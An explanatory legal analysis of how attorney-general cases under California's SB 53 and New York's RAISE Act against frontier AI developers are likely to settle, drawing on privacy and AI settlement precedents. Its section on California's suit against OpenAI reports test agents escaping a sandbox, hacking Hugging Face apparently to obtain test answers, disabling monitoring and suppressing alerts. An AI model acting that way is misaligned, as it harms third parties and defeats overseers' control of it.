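# How State Attorney-General Cases Against Frontier AI Developers Are Likely to Be Settled

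## What the frontier AI laws require and how attorneys general end their cases

An attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state. AGs advise and defend the state government, and they can investigate companies and sue them in the state's name, most often under statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. Most AGs are elected. California and New York recently passed laws for their AGs to enforce on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

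AGs take few of these cases against companies to a verdict. Those that produce a result mostly end in a negotiated agreement in which the company promises to change its conduct and often pays something. No such agreement under SB 53 had become public by mid-November 2026, so predictions about how frontier AI cases will end have to rest on the wording of the two laws and on AGs' record in older fields such as privacy and data security.

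### Who the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the main terms, and New York has copied its definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers face civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

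Both states also define catastrophic risk the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

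New York adopted this wording by amendment. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The lawyers' alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 almost word for word in places. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

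### The duties

| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Publish it, implement it and comply with it; describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | The same ten topics, but describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them |
| Changes to the framework | Review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Same |
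| Transparency report | Publish by the time of deploying a new or substantially modified model | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | Report to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to believe, that one occurred |
| Risk from internal use (large developers) | Send summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
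| False statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk; for large developers, none about keeping to the framework either | Same |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or punishing safety staff who report dangers or violations | No equivalent |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Disclosure statement every two years, naming major owners; a share of the office's costs |

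The frontier AI framework, a company's written protocol for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, matters most for settlements. Its ten topics include the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and its handling of risk from models it runs only in-house. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise in it is a violation that an AG can sue over.

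Transparency reports contain less information. A smaller frontier developer need only give product facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large one must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already release alongside a model. The report is due when a model is deployed, which both laws define as making it available to a third party for use. This excludes models that a company is still testing or keeps for itself. For those, the regular disclosure is the summary of internal-use risk, which the company sends to a state office in confidence.

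The best-known incident of 2026 happened during testing. In July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of an offline space, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A developer may not have to report such an attack as a critical safety incident. The definition covers tampering with or stealing model weights where death or injury results, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test built to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Read literally, the definition includes a break-in that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion only if the model also deceived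 its developer in that way. An AG who wants to act on a lesser attack may have to rely on the framework duty, the ban on false statements, or older consumer law.

The ban on false statements is the duty closest to what AGs already do, since deception is central to consumer protection. It includes a defence for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53's whistleblower rules give California's AG a source of evidence that New York's law does not provide. A developer may not prevent employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents from telling the AG about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

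California and New York divide the work differently. In California, companies report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and only the AG can sue for the penalty. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, receives the reports, writes rules, collects the fees, and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register. New York's AG sues over missing or non-compliant documents, unreported incidents, false statements, and failures by companies to follow their own frameworks. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. New York's office must consider passing them to the AG but need not do so, so the AG could first learn of an incident from the press.

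### Rules that companies write for themselves

Neither law names a test that a model must pass or a level of danger at which training must stop. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, and later state how far they were involved in assessing a given model. A developer that described a very limited role for them, and then reported one, would seem to have met both duties. It can also rewrite its framework at any time without official approval, as long as it publishes the change and a justification on time. In its findings, the California legislature gives the aim as "to create more transparency" and says that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

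The arrangement rewards vague drafting, because a company cannot easily break an imprecise promise. Small differences in New York's wording could matter here. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks required by New York and California identical, but only New York's must describe the company's practices "in detail". A New York AG could argue that a framework full of generalities itself violates the law, an argument that would be harder for California's AG to make. New York's office may also add reporting and publication requirements by rule, though the statute's examples (information after an incident, sharing plans, sending frameworks to the office) all concern information rather than how a company tests.

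A settlement can go further than either statute because the company agrees to the terms. AGs have negotiated such terms in privacy cases. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026), from a law firm that defends companies against AGs, describes a $12.2 million Alabama settlement in which a gaming platform accepted age checks by facial estimation and government ID, and limits on communications involving minors. The firm observes that settlements routinely spell out AGs' expectations in far more detail than statutes or regulations do. A similar frontier AI settlement would require a named evaluation on a fixed schedule, or an outside checker with real access, instead of whatever the company chose to put in its framework. Whether a developer would sign such terms depends a good deal on what it fears a court might impose if it refused.

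### From incident to signed settlement

Cases can start when a consumer complains, an employee talks, or an incident makes the news. The Hugging Face matter started with news coverage. California AG Rob Bonta then announced a formal investigation and in late September served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents and answers that an AG can issue before suing. Many states call this a civil investigative demand. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) presented the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

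Other states often join, and a quarter of the matters that Troutman Pepper Locke tracks involve five or more states. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that by October 1 Iowa's AG, Brenna Bird, was leading a 15-state coalition also seeking information from OpenAI. A joint inquiry helps the company in one way, because it can settle with all the states in a single negotiation. The states in such a coalition cannot use SB 53, whose penalty only California's AG can seek, so they have to rely on their own general statutes.

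What the company hands over at this stage affects the bargaining, because an AG's lawyers can draft precise terms only about practices they understand. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the AG's office and would continue to. Troutman Pepper Locke advises clients that substantive early engagement makes a matter more likely to close without formal action or with narrower terms. That advice may be sound, but the firm's dataset can't confirm it because it has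 no closing dates.

The two sides then negotiate, exchanging drafts for months or longer. If talks stall, or if the AG wants a judge involved, the office files suit, as Bonta did against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Suing seldom ends the negotiation, and an AG may file a complaint and an agreed resolution on the same day. After signing, the company spends years carrying out its promises, reporting on them, and often paying an outsider to check its compliance.

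A settlement usually takes one of two forms. An assurance, which some states call an assurance of voluntary compliance and others an assurance of discontinuance, is a promise to the AG that ends an investigation without a court judgment. A stipulated judgment, also called a consent judgment or consent decree, is a court judgment whose terms both sides have agreed to, so a company that violates it can be brought before a judge. The two forms have similar contents. Injunctive terms require or forbid conduct other than payment. There may be an assessor, an outside professional who periodically examines the company's compliance programme, or a monitor, who has continuing access to the company and a mandate to test, recommend and report to the government. The company normally signs a no-admission clause, which lets it settle without conceding that it broke the law. In return for its promises and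 money, it gets a release, which is the government's promise not to sue again over the same conduct. A sunset sets the date or condition on which the obligations end.

### How recent state cases ended

Troutman Pepper Locke counts 307 state enforcement activities on privacy, cybersecurity and AI from 2020 through April 2026. Of these, 203 concern privacy, 68 cybersecurity and 36 AI. The yearly total rose from 31 in 2022 to 99 in 2025, and the first four months of 2026 added 43. Excluding published guidance and industry-wide sweeps leaves 259 investigations and actions, of which 63, or 24 percent, led to a payment. Twelve very large settlements make up 96 percent of the $5.52 billion in total payments. The median of the other 51 payments was $530,000, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above SB 53's threshold.

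The firm treats the remaining 196 as matters that closed without money, often through a consent order or some other non-financial agreement. But it recorded no closing dates, so the 196 mix investigations that were still open in April 2026 with those that AGs dropped or settled for promises alone. The firm also appears to have undercounted payments. Its text describes a $12.75 million California settlement with a carmaker early in 2026, as well as Alabama's with the gaming platform, but its table for January to April shows only $560,000 from two matters. About a quarter is therefore better taken as a minimum for the share of matters that end in payment. The count doesn't show how many ended in a signed document of any kind.

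Of the 12 AI entries from early 2026, only four are investigations or actions against a company, and none of those lists a payment. The other eight are guidance documents, statements of priorities or a coalition letter to Congress. Across all 36 AI entries, the firm labeled only three as AI or model safety and one as offensive cyber use. Its labels for deceptive practices, fraud and synthetic media are all more common. Later litigation has largely followed that pattern. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states already had cases against OpenAI when California sued in November. Those cases concern what ChatGPT tells children and vulnerable adults.

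## What a court could order without the company's agreement

A company negotiating with an AG has to estimate what a judge would impose if the talks failed. Under SB 53 alone, a court could only fine the company. It would need older and broader law to order changes to how the company tests its models. California's AG used that law when he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

### The penalty clauses

SB 53's enforcement provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law bans, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million. Only the AG can seek it. The provision does not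 mention injunctions, which are court orders that require or forbid conduct.

The word "compliant" helps an AG because a company can still be fined if it publishes a framework that skips one of the ten required topics. "Per violation" is harder to apply because the section doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer that skipped a promised evaluation on three models may have committed one violation or three. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

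A developer could argue that the legislature left injunctions out of SB 53 on purpose. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have expressly allowed the AG to seek an injunction. SB 53 lets a whistleblower ask a court for a temporary injunction against retaliation, so its drafters knew how to authorize injunctions. After the Hugging Face attack, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and on obligations to prevent losses of control.

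The amended RAISE Act attaches civil penalties to the same four failures. Its higher cap for repeat violations makes it a little harder for a company to treat fines as a running cost. To get an order governing conduct, New York's AG can use an older law, Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which allows the AG to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The law's definition of "repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person. Its best-known recent use was the civil fraud case against Donald Trump and his company. In August 2025 an intermediate appeals court threw out the penalty of roughly $500 million as excessive but left the restrictions on the business in place.

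### Injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law

California's closest equivalent is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, issued before any of the 2026 incidents, says the legislature worded the law broadly enough to cover new kinds of misconduct. Under section 17203, a court can enjoin anyone who engages, has engaged or proposes to engage in unfair competition. It can make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the practice, including appointing a receiver to take charge of property or a business on the court's behalf. Public officials can also seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

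Under the UCL's "unlawful" branch, a business practice that breaks another law also violates the UCL and is subject to its remedies. An AG could therefore try to use a breach of SB 53, such as ignoring a published framework, to seek an injunction, which SB 53 doesn't mention. No court has yet decided whether this works.

The AG has a good case for a UCL injunction based on violations of SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed the statute's private right to sue. Section 17205 makes the UCL's remedies cumulative to those in other state laws unless a law expressly says otherwise. SB 53's exclusivity sentence covers "a civil penalty described in this section", and an injunction is a different remedy.

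A developer would respond that the legislature designed a mild, disclosure-based scheme with a capped fine, and that borrowing SB 53 violations under the UCL would undo that compromise. District attorneys, some city attorneys and private people who have lost money can all sue under the UCL, so borrowing would let plaintiffs enforce SB 53 who can't sue under the statute itself. The developer could also cite *Cel-Tech* (1999), where the California Supreme Court held that a UCL plaintiff cannot attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But the court also distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to prohibit it, and SB 53 doesn't expressly permit careless testing. The concern about other plaintiffs doesn't apply when the AG sues, so the AG would probably win this point.

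Winning a court order might not achieve much. If a company violated its own framework, the court would naturally order it to follow the framework, but SB 53 allows the company to rewrite the framework whenever it likes. In early 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had launched a model with high cybersecurity risk without special safeguards that OpenAI's framework required (Fortune, 2026). If an AG had sued and won, OpenAI could have added the safeguards or amended the framework and published a justification.

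The other two branches don't depend on what a company wrote in its framework. A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public. The AG need not prove intent or show that anyone relied on the statement, and this branch has no equivalent of the good-faith defence in SB 53's ban on false statements. But a company could obey an order against deception by dropping its claims about safe testing without changing the testing. The AG would do better with the "unfair" branch if the goal is to change the testing. Courts applying that branch have often weighed the harm a practice does against its usefulness, which gives a judge room to require better containment, but it is the least predictable of the three branches.

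Whichever branch the AG uses, California courts generally refuse to enjoin a completed wrong unless it is likely to recur, so a company that has rebuilt its test environment has a real defence. An AG who wants an order before trial gets some help from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). Under that case, if a statute specifically provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably prove a violation, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The UCL specifically provides for injunctions, but SB 53's penalty section does not.

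### Abating a public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. California's Civil Code requires that it affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, though not all of them equally. Section 3494 of the code allows an authorized public officer to abate it, meaning to have it removed. This remedy can cost far more than a fine because its size depends on the hazard. In 2014, after ten California cities and counties sued over lead paint, a trial judge ordered three manufacturers to put $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. An appeals court upheld most of the reasoning in 2017 but limited the fund to homes built before 1951.

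Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not reach the marketing of a lawful product. A frontier developer would cite that case, but the analogy is imperfect because Johnson & Johnson lost control of its pills once it sold them. A developer testing a model in-house runs the agents on its own computers and can switch them off, which is closer to the traditional nuisance of a factory polluting a river.

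The state will find it harder to show that the public has been harmed. An attack on one company's servers interferes with that company's private rights, and the company can sue over it on its own. The state has to show that the testing endangers many people, and a judge may hesitate to call a risk a nuisance when most of the harm has not yet happened.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The suit that will test these theories arose from events that OpenAI made public on July 21, 2026. Experimental models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. According to the Associated Press, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability to get into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Xinhua's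 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the complaint, reported that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they had been after the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

SB 53's duty to report incidents may not have covered the attack, since nobody was hurt. The duty also excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. KQED reported that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is somewhat too broad because OpenAI's test measured hacking. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

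AG Rob Bonta served his subpoena on September 30. Fifteen other AGs wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand that the company preserve its records. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reported that the records they wanted included any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself about escaping the company's controls.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He mainly alleges that, for training and experiments, OpenAI removes safeguards that it builds into its public models, while assuring the public that it strictly controls those experiments. The California Department of Justice alleges in the complaint that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The Department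 also describes other intrusions, including one into foreign government databases holding health information and one that gave agents administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Some came before July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the alleged access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that these are self-reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The details of each incident matter a great deal to the case, and the two sides are fighting over them. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer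 hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the investigation.

The case appears not to seek SB 53 penalties. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and Civil Code section 3494, the reported penalty claim is the UCL's $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and news accounts of the two claims mention no SB 53 count. The UCL claim may still borrow SB 53 as one of its unlawful practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's framework duty, but the same failure could be deceptive under the UCL if OpenAI had advertised the policies. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the 31-page filing as objecting to misleading statements, deficient safety procedures and the testing of a product known to be dangerous without oversight.

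Bonta wants orders that OpenAI stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, and pay restitution and disgorgement. Restitution returns money to people whom the company misled. Disgorgement takes away profits, and California added it to the AG's powers in 2023 after its Supreme Court had ruled that the UCL allowed only restitution. Disgorgement could be hard to calculate here, because the state would have to trace profits to experiments that OpenAI did not sell to customers. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge could well order both, but would have to decide how much monitoring to require, who would do it, and how isolated the environments must be. Industry practice is a poor guide to those decisions. CyberScoop reports that METR, a nonprofit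 that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

The penalties depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If the court instead counted misleading communications, the total could be far higher. California courts counted communications in the state's case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI has far more users than Johnson & Johnson had patients, so Bonta has good reason to focus the case on OpenAI's public assurances.

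OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes its spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak legal defence because a practice can be unfair or a nuisance even if competitors share it, but it does bear on whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably by the standards of the field. The argument may also interest the next defendant. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

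The improvements are a better defence, because they make a repeat less likely. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments and much more investment in stopping misbehaving agents quickly. Bonta responds by pointing to later events, citing OpenAI's own report in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. On the nuisance claim, OpenAI can point to the limited damage at Hugging Face, and Bonta can point to the variety of other systems that OpenAI's agents entered. If his account of the other intrusions holds up, he seems to have the stronger argument on whether the danger continues. His claim that the danger amounts to a public nuisance is more doubtful.

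No court had ruled on any of this by mid-November 2026. As in California, the Florida Attorney General has asked for both an injunction under a consumer-protection statute and abatement of a nuisance, in a suit over harm from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

### New Mexico's verdict against Meta and the case for settling

New Mexico took Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to trial on the same two theories over the safety of children on its platforms. In 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer-protection law, which allows up to $5,000 per wilful violation, so the penalty implies at least 75,000 violations. The nuisance claim brought a further $567 million award, for a total of $942 million. Under SB 53, a court could impose about that much for 942 violations at the maximum penalty. Meta said after the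 verdict that it would appeal.

Those numbers don't carry over directly to frontier developers. At California's rate, 75,000 violations would cost at most $187.5 million per defendant. A judge would set the figure, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks UCL penalties. Jurors could also picture Meta's very many young users in the state that sued it, while most of the harm Bonta alleges fell on organizations or hasn't happened yet. The nuisance award is the more worrying precedent for a developer because abatement has no per-violation cap.

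Settling spares a developer that uncertainty and gives it a say in the wording of duties its engineers would have to carry out. It also keeps the company's internal records out of a public trial. That could matter more to OpenAI than the money, because the complaint concerns 50 or more incidents that OpenAI has never described publicly, and at least eight other states were already suing it over ChatGPT. A judge's findings against OpenAI could also help later plaintiffs.

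By settling, the AG avoids the risk of a ruling that would weaken later cases of this kind, such as one holding that SB 53 leaves no room for a UCL injunction or that dangerous testing cannot be a public nuisance. Settling also saves years. The lead paint suit began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million, about a quarter of the original judgment. And a developer can agree to terms that a judge might refuse to impose, such as giving an outside evaluator access to unreleased models.

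If Bonta settled now, the agreement's testing duties would be based largely on OpenAI's own account of what went wrong, because he doesn't yet know what happened in most of the 80 incidents. He could reduce this problem by making full incident records a condition of the talks, or by continuing the suit until a judge orders OpenAI to produce them, and then settling.

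## Assurances: settlements signed without a court judgment

States give assurances different names, but the name matters little. When 40 states settled with Google over location data in 2022, their assurance of voluntary compliance included a footnote making it an assurance of discontinuance as well. The state statute that applies matters much more, because it determines whether a judge sees the document and what the AG can do if the company breaks it.

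### How an assurance works

Section 63(15) of New York's Executive Law (New York State Senate, *General duties*) lets the AG accept an assurance wherever the AG could bring a civil action to enforce a state law. That will include the RAISE Act once it takes effect, because the AG can sue for its penalties. Texas and Massachusetts tie the power to their consumer protection statutes, which are the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, or DTPA, in Texas (Texas Public Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*) and chapter 93A in Massachusetts (Massachusetts Legislature, *Assurance of discontinuance of unlawful method or practice*). In all three states a later breach is "prima facie" evidence, which proves a point unless the other side rebuts it.

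| | New York, Executive Law 63(15) | Texas, DTPA 17.58 | Massachusetts, chapter 93A, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | Any state law the AG can enforce by civil action | The DTPA | Chapter 93A |
| Court's part | None required | A district court must approve it | The AG files it with Suffolk Superior Court |
| Payments mentioned | The AG's reasonable costs | Return of money or property to those affected | Investigation costs, restitution, or money held in escrow |
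| Admission of past violation | Not addressed | None | Not addressed |
| Reopening the matter | Not addressed | At any time | At any time, in the public interest |
| What a breach proves | Prima facie, a violation of the law concerned | Prima facie, a violation of the DTPA | Prima facie, an unfair or deceptive practice |

None of these statutes regulates how the two sides negotiate. A signed assurance goes to a judge in Texas, but the New York attorney general need not send one to a court.

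If the company later breaks its promise, the AG has to file a new lawsuit claiming that the company violated the underlying law. Proof of the broken promise establishes that violation unless the company rebuts it, and the AG can then seek any remedy the underlying law offers. The company normally isn't in contempt, because it has not disobeyed a judge's order. Under the Texas statute, a breach serves only as rebuttable proof of a violation, even though a judge has approved the document. A few states go further, including Pennsylvania, whose consumer law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of an assurance filed in court.

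The presumption is strongest when the promise repeats a legal duty. If a developer settles a RAISE Act case by promising to report incidents within 72 hours and then reports one after two weeks, it has broken both the promise and the Act, and it has almost no defense. If it instead skipped a quarterly test by an outside evaluator, which it had promised but the Act does not require, the AG could still invoke the presumption, but the developer could answer that it had complied with the Act and with its own framework. The terms that go beyond the statute, which an AG most wants from a settlement, are therefore the hardest to enforce this way.

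New York's higher penalty cap applies only after a first violation, so a company that signed its assurance without admitting anything could argue that a later breach was its first violation.

The parties can fix some of this in the text, for example by agreeing that a court may enforce the assurance directly, as Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest did in 2025.

### California's practice

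Neither of the California statutes that matter here, the Unfair Competition Law and SB 53, has an assurance clause. In consumer cases, the California AG normally files a complaint along with a judgment that the company has already accepted. California was not among the 40 states in the Google assurance. The Hill's *Google settles with California for $93M over location privacy allegations* reports that Bonta filed his own complaint against Google with a proposed stipulated judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays $93 Million to Settle California Privacy Accusations* (2023) reports that he filed in Santa Clara County, nearly a year after the other states had settled.

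California's AG can sign an ordinary contract, as Bonta did with OpenAI in October 2025 in a memorandum of understanding about the company's restructuring. But to enforce such a contract, an AG has to rely on contract law, without the presumption that the three assurance statutes provide. Bonta has already sued in the present case against OpenAI, so a settlement would almost certainly take the form of a judgment. The first assurance under a frontier AI law seems more likely to come from New York than from California.

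### Texas and Pieces Technologies

AGs have already used assurances against companies that sell or use AI. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that summarizes patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes for hospital staff. It advertised that its "severe hallucination rate", or how often its output is seriously false or misleading, was less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that AG Ken Paxton's office found the accuracy claims "likely inaccurate" and thought they might have deceived the hospitals.

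Paxton announced the enforcement initiative behind the case in June 2024. By late August, the state and Pieces had negotiated a settlement and release and petitioned a district court to approve the assurance (Holland & Knight, 2024). Paxton announced the settlement on September 18 (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). If the investigation began with the initiative, it took less than three months.

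Pieces paid no penalty. Its main duty concerns the numbers in its advertising. Whenever it uses a metric or benchmark, it must clearly disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes an alternative, which is to have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also give customers documentation of:

- the data and models it used in training
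- the intended uses of its products
- known or reasonably knowable risks, including physical injury from inaccurate output
- misuses that make errors or harm more likely.

The assurance ends after five years, and Pieces says that Texas can rescind it after one year if the company asks.

Disclosure will often be cheaper than an audit, and nobody checks the calculations of a company that chooses it. A hospital could at least see that Pieces had defined the category "severe" itself. The assurance does not set a maximum error rate or require a particular test. Under similar terms, a frontier developer that claimed its model refuses almost all requests for help with weapons would have to explain what it meant. It could keep the same test, however weak, as long as it described the test honestly.

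The parties then disagreed publicly about what they had signed. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said Paxton's press release misrepresented the assurance, which by the company's account covered only hallucination rates and never mentioned the safety of its products. The company was right that the allegation concerned one statistic, but the assurance also required it to warn hospitals about physical injury, which is a safety matter. A trial would have tested whether the rate was accurate. The settlement left that question open, so Pieces could keep defending its figure.

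### Massachusetts and Earnest

The settlement that Massachusetts AG Andrea Joy Campbell announced with Earnest Operations in July 2025 went much further into the company's operations. Earnest makes and refinances student loans, and uses models to decide who gets a loan and at what rate. Her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. It also alleges that Earnest automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons, and never tested its models for discriminatory effects.

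One allegation against Earnest resembles a breach of the framework duty in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The company's written policy called for its compliance officer to receive a certification that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending rules, but the officer never received one. Massachusetts has no frontier AI statute, so Campbell's office treated this as part of an unfair or deceptive practice, reasoning that borrowers expected the company to have adequate safeguards.

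Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million within 30 days. It agreed to stop using the college default rate and school rank, to drop the green-card rule, and to build a system for overseeing its models. An internal team with a named chair must supervise testing, and employees must be able to raise concerns with it without reprisal. Earnest must test its lending models for discrimination every year, and again after trigger events such as a model update, a credible employee complaint or a change in industry practice. At least once a year it must make an inventory of every model, with its training and testing data, parameters in use, dates of use and test results.

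The Earnest settlement is the closest precedent for a frontier AI assurance because its duties apply to models and not only to advertising. A frontier developer could accept most of them with few changes, especially the inventory and the retesting after an update. The terms let Earnest choose its testing methods and set no passing score, although it must make its models comply with fair-lending law. That law gives a lender a standard to test against, for example by comparing approval rates across racial groups. Frontier developers lack such a standard, since no statute defines how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

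Campbell's office could wait 11 months after the assurance takes effect for its first full report. Earnest has up to 180 days to review its own compliance, then 90 days to correct what it finds and 60 more to report. Annual reports follow for three years. An outside reviewer is optional, but the AG can demand raw data on Massachusetts borrowers at any time with reasonable notice. A frontier developer could replace the model that caused the problem within 11 months.

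The enforcement clause is stronger than the statute. If the AG thinks Earnest has broken the terms, her office must first notify the company, give it ten days to respond and meet within two weeks. After that she can go to Suffolk Superior Court, because Earnest consented to the court's continuing jurisdiction to enforce or modify the assurance. The court can order Earnest to run a test it promised without first deciding whether skipping the test broke chapter 93A. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes the assurance as "used in place of a court order". That was true when it was signed, but it understates how easily the state can get an order.

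### Google and 40 states

States used an assurance to settle a large privacy case against Google. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept tracking people's locations after they had turned off a setting called Location History. A second setting, Web & App Activity, was on by default and continued to store some of the data. The states began investigating, and in November 2022 Google agreed to pay $391.5 million. Fortune (2022) reported that the AGs called the agreement the largest multistate privacy settlement in US history.

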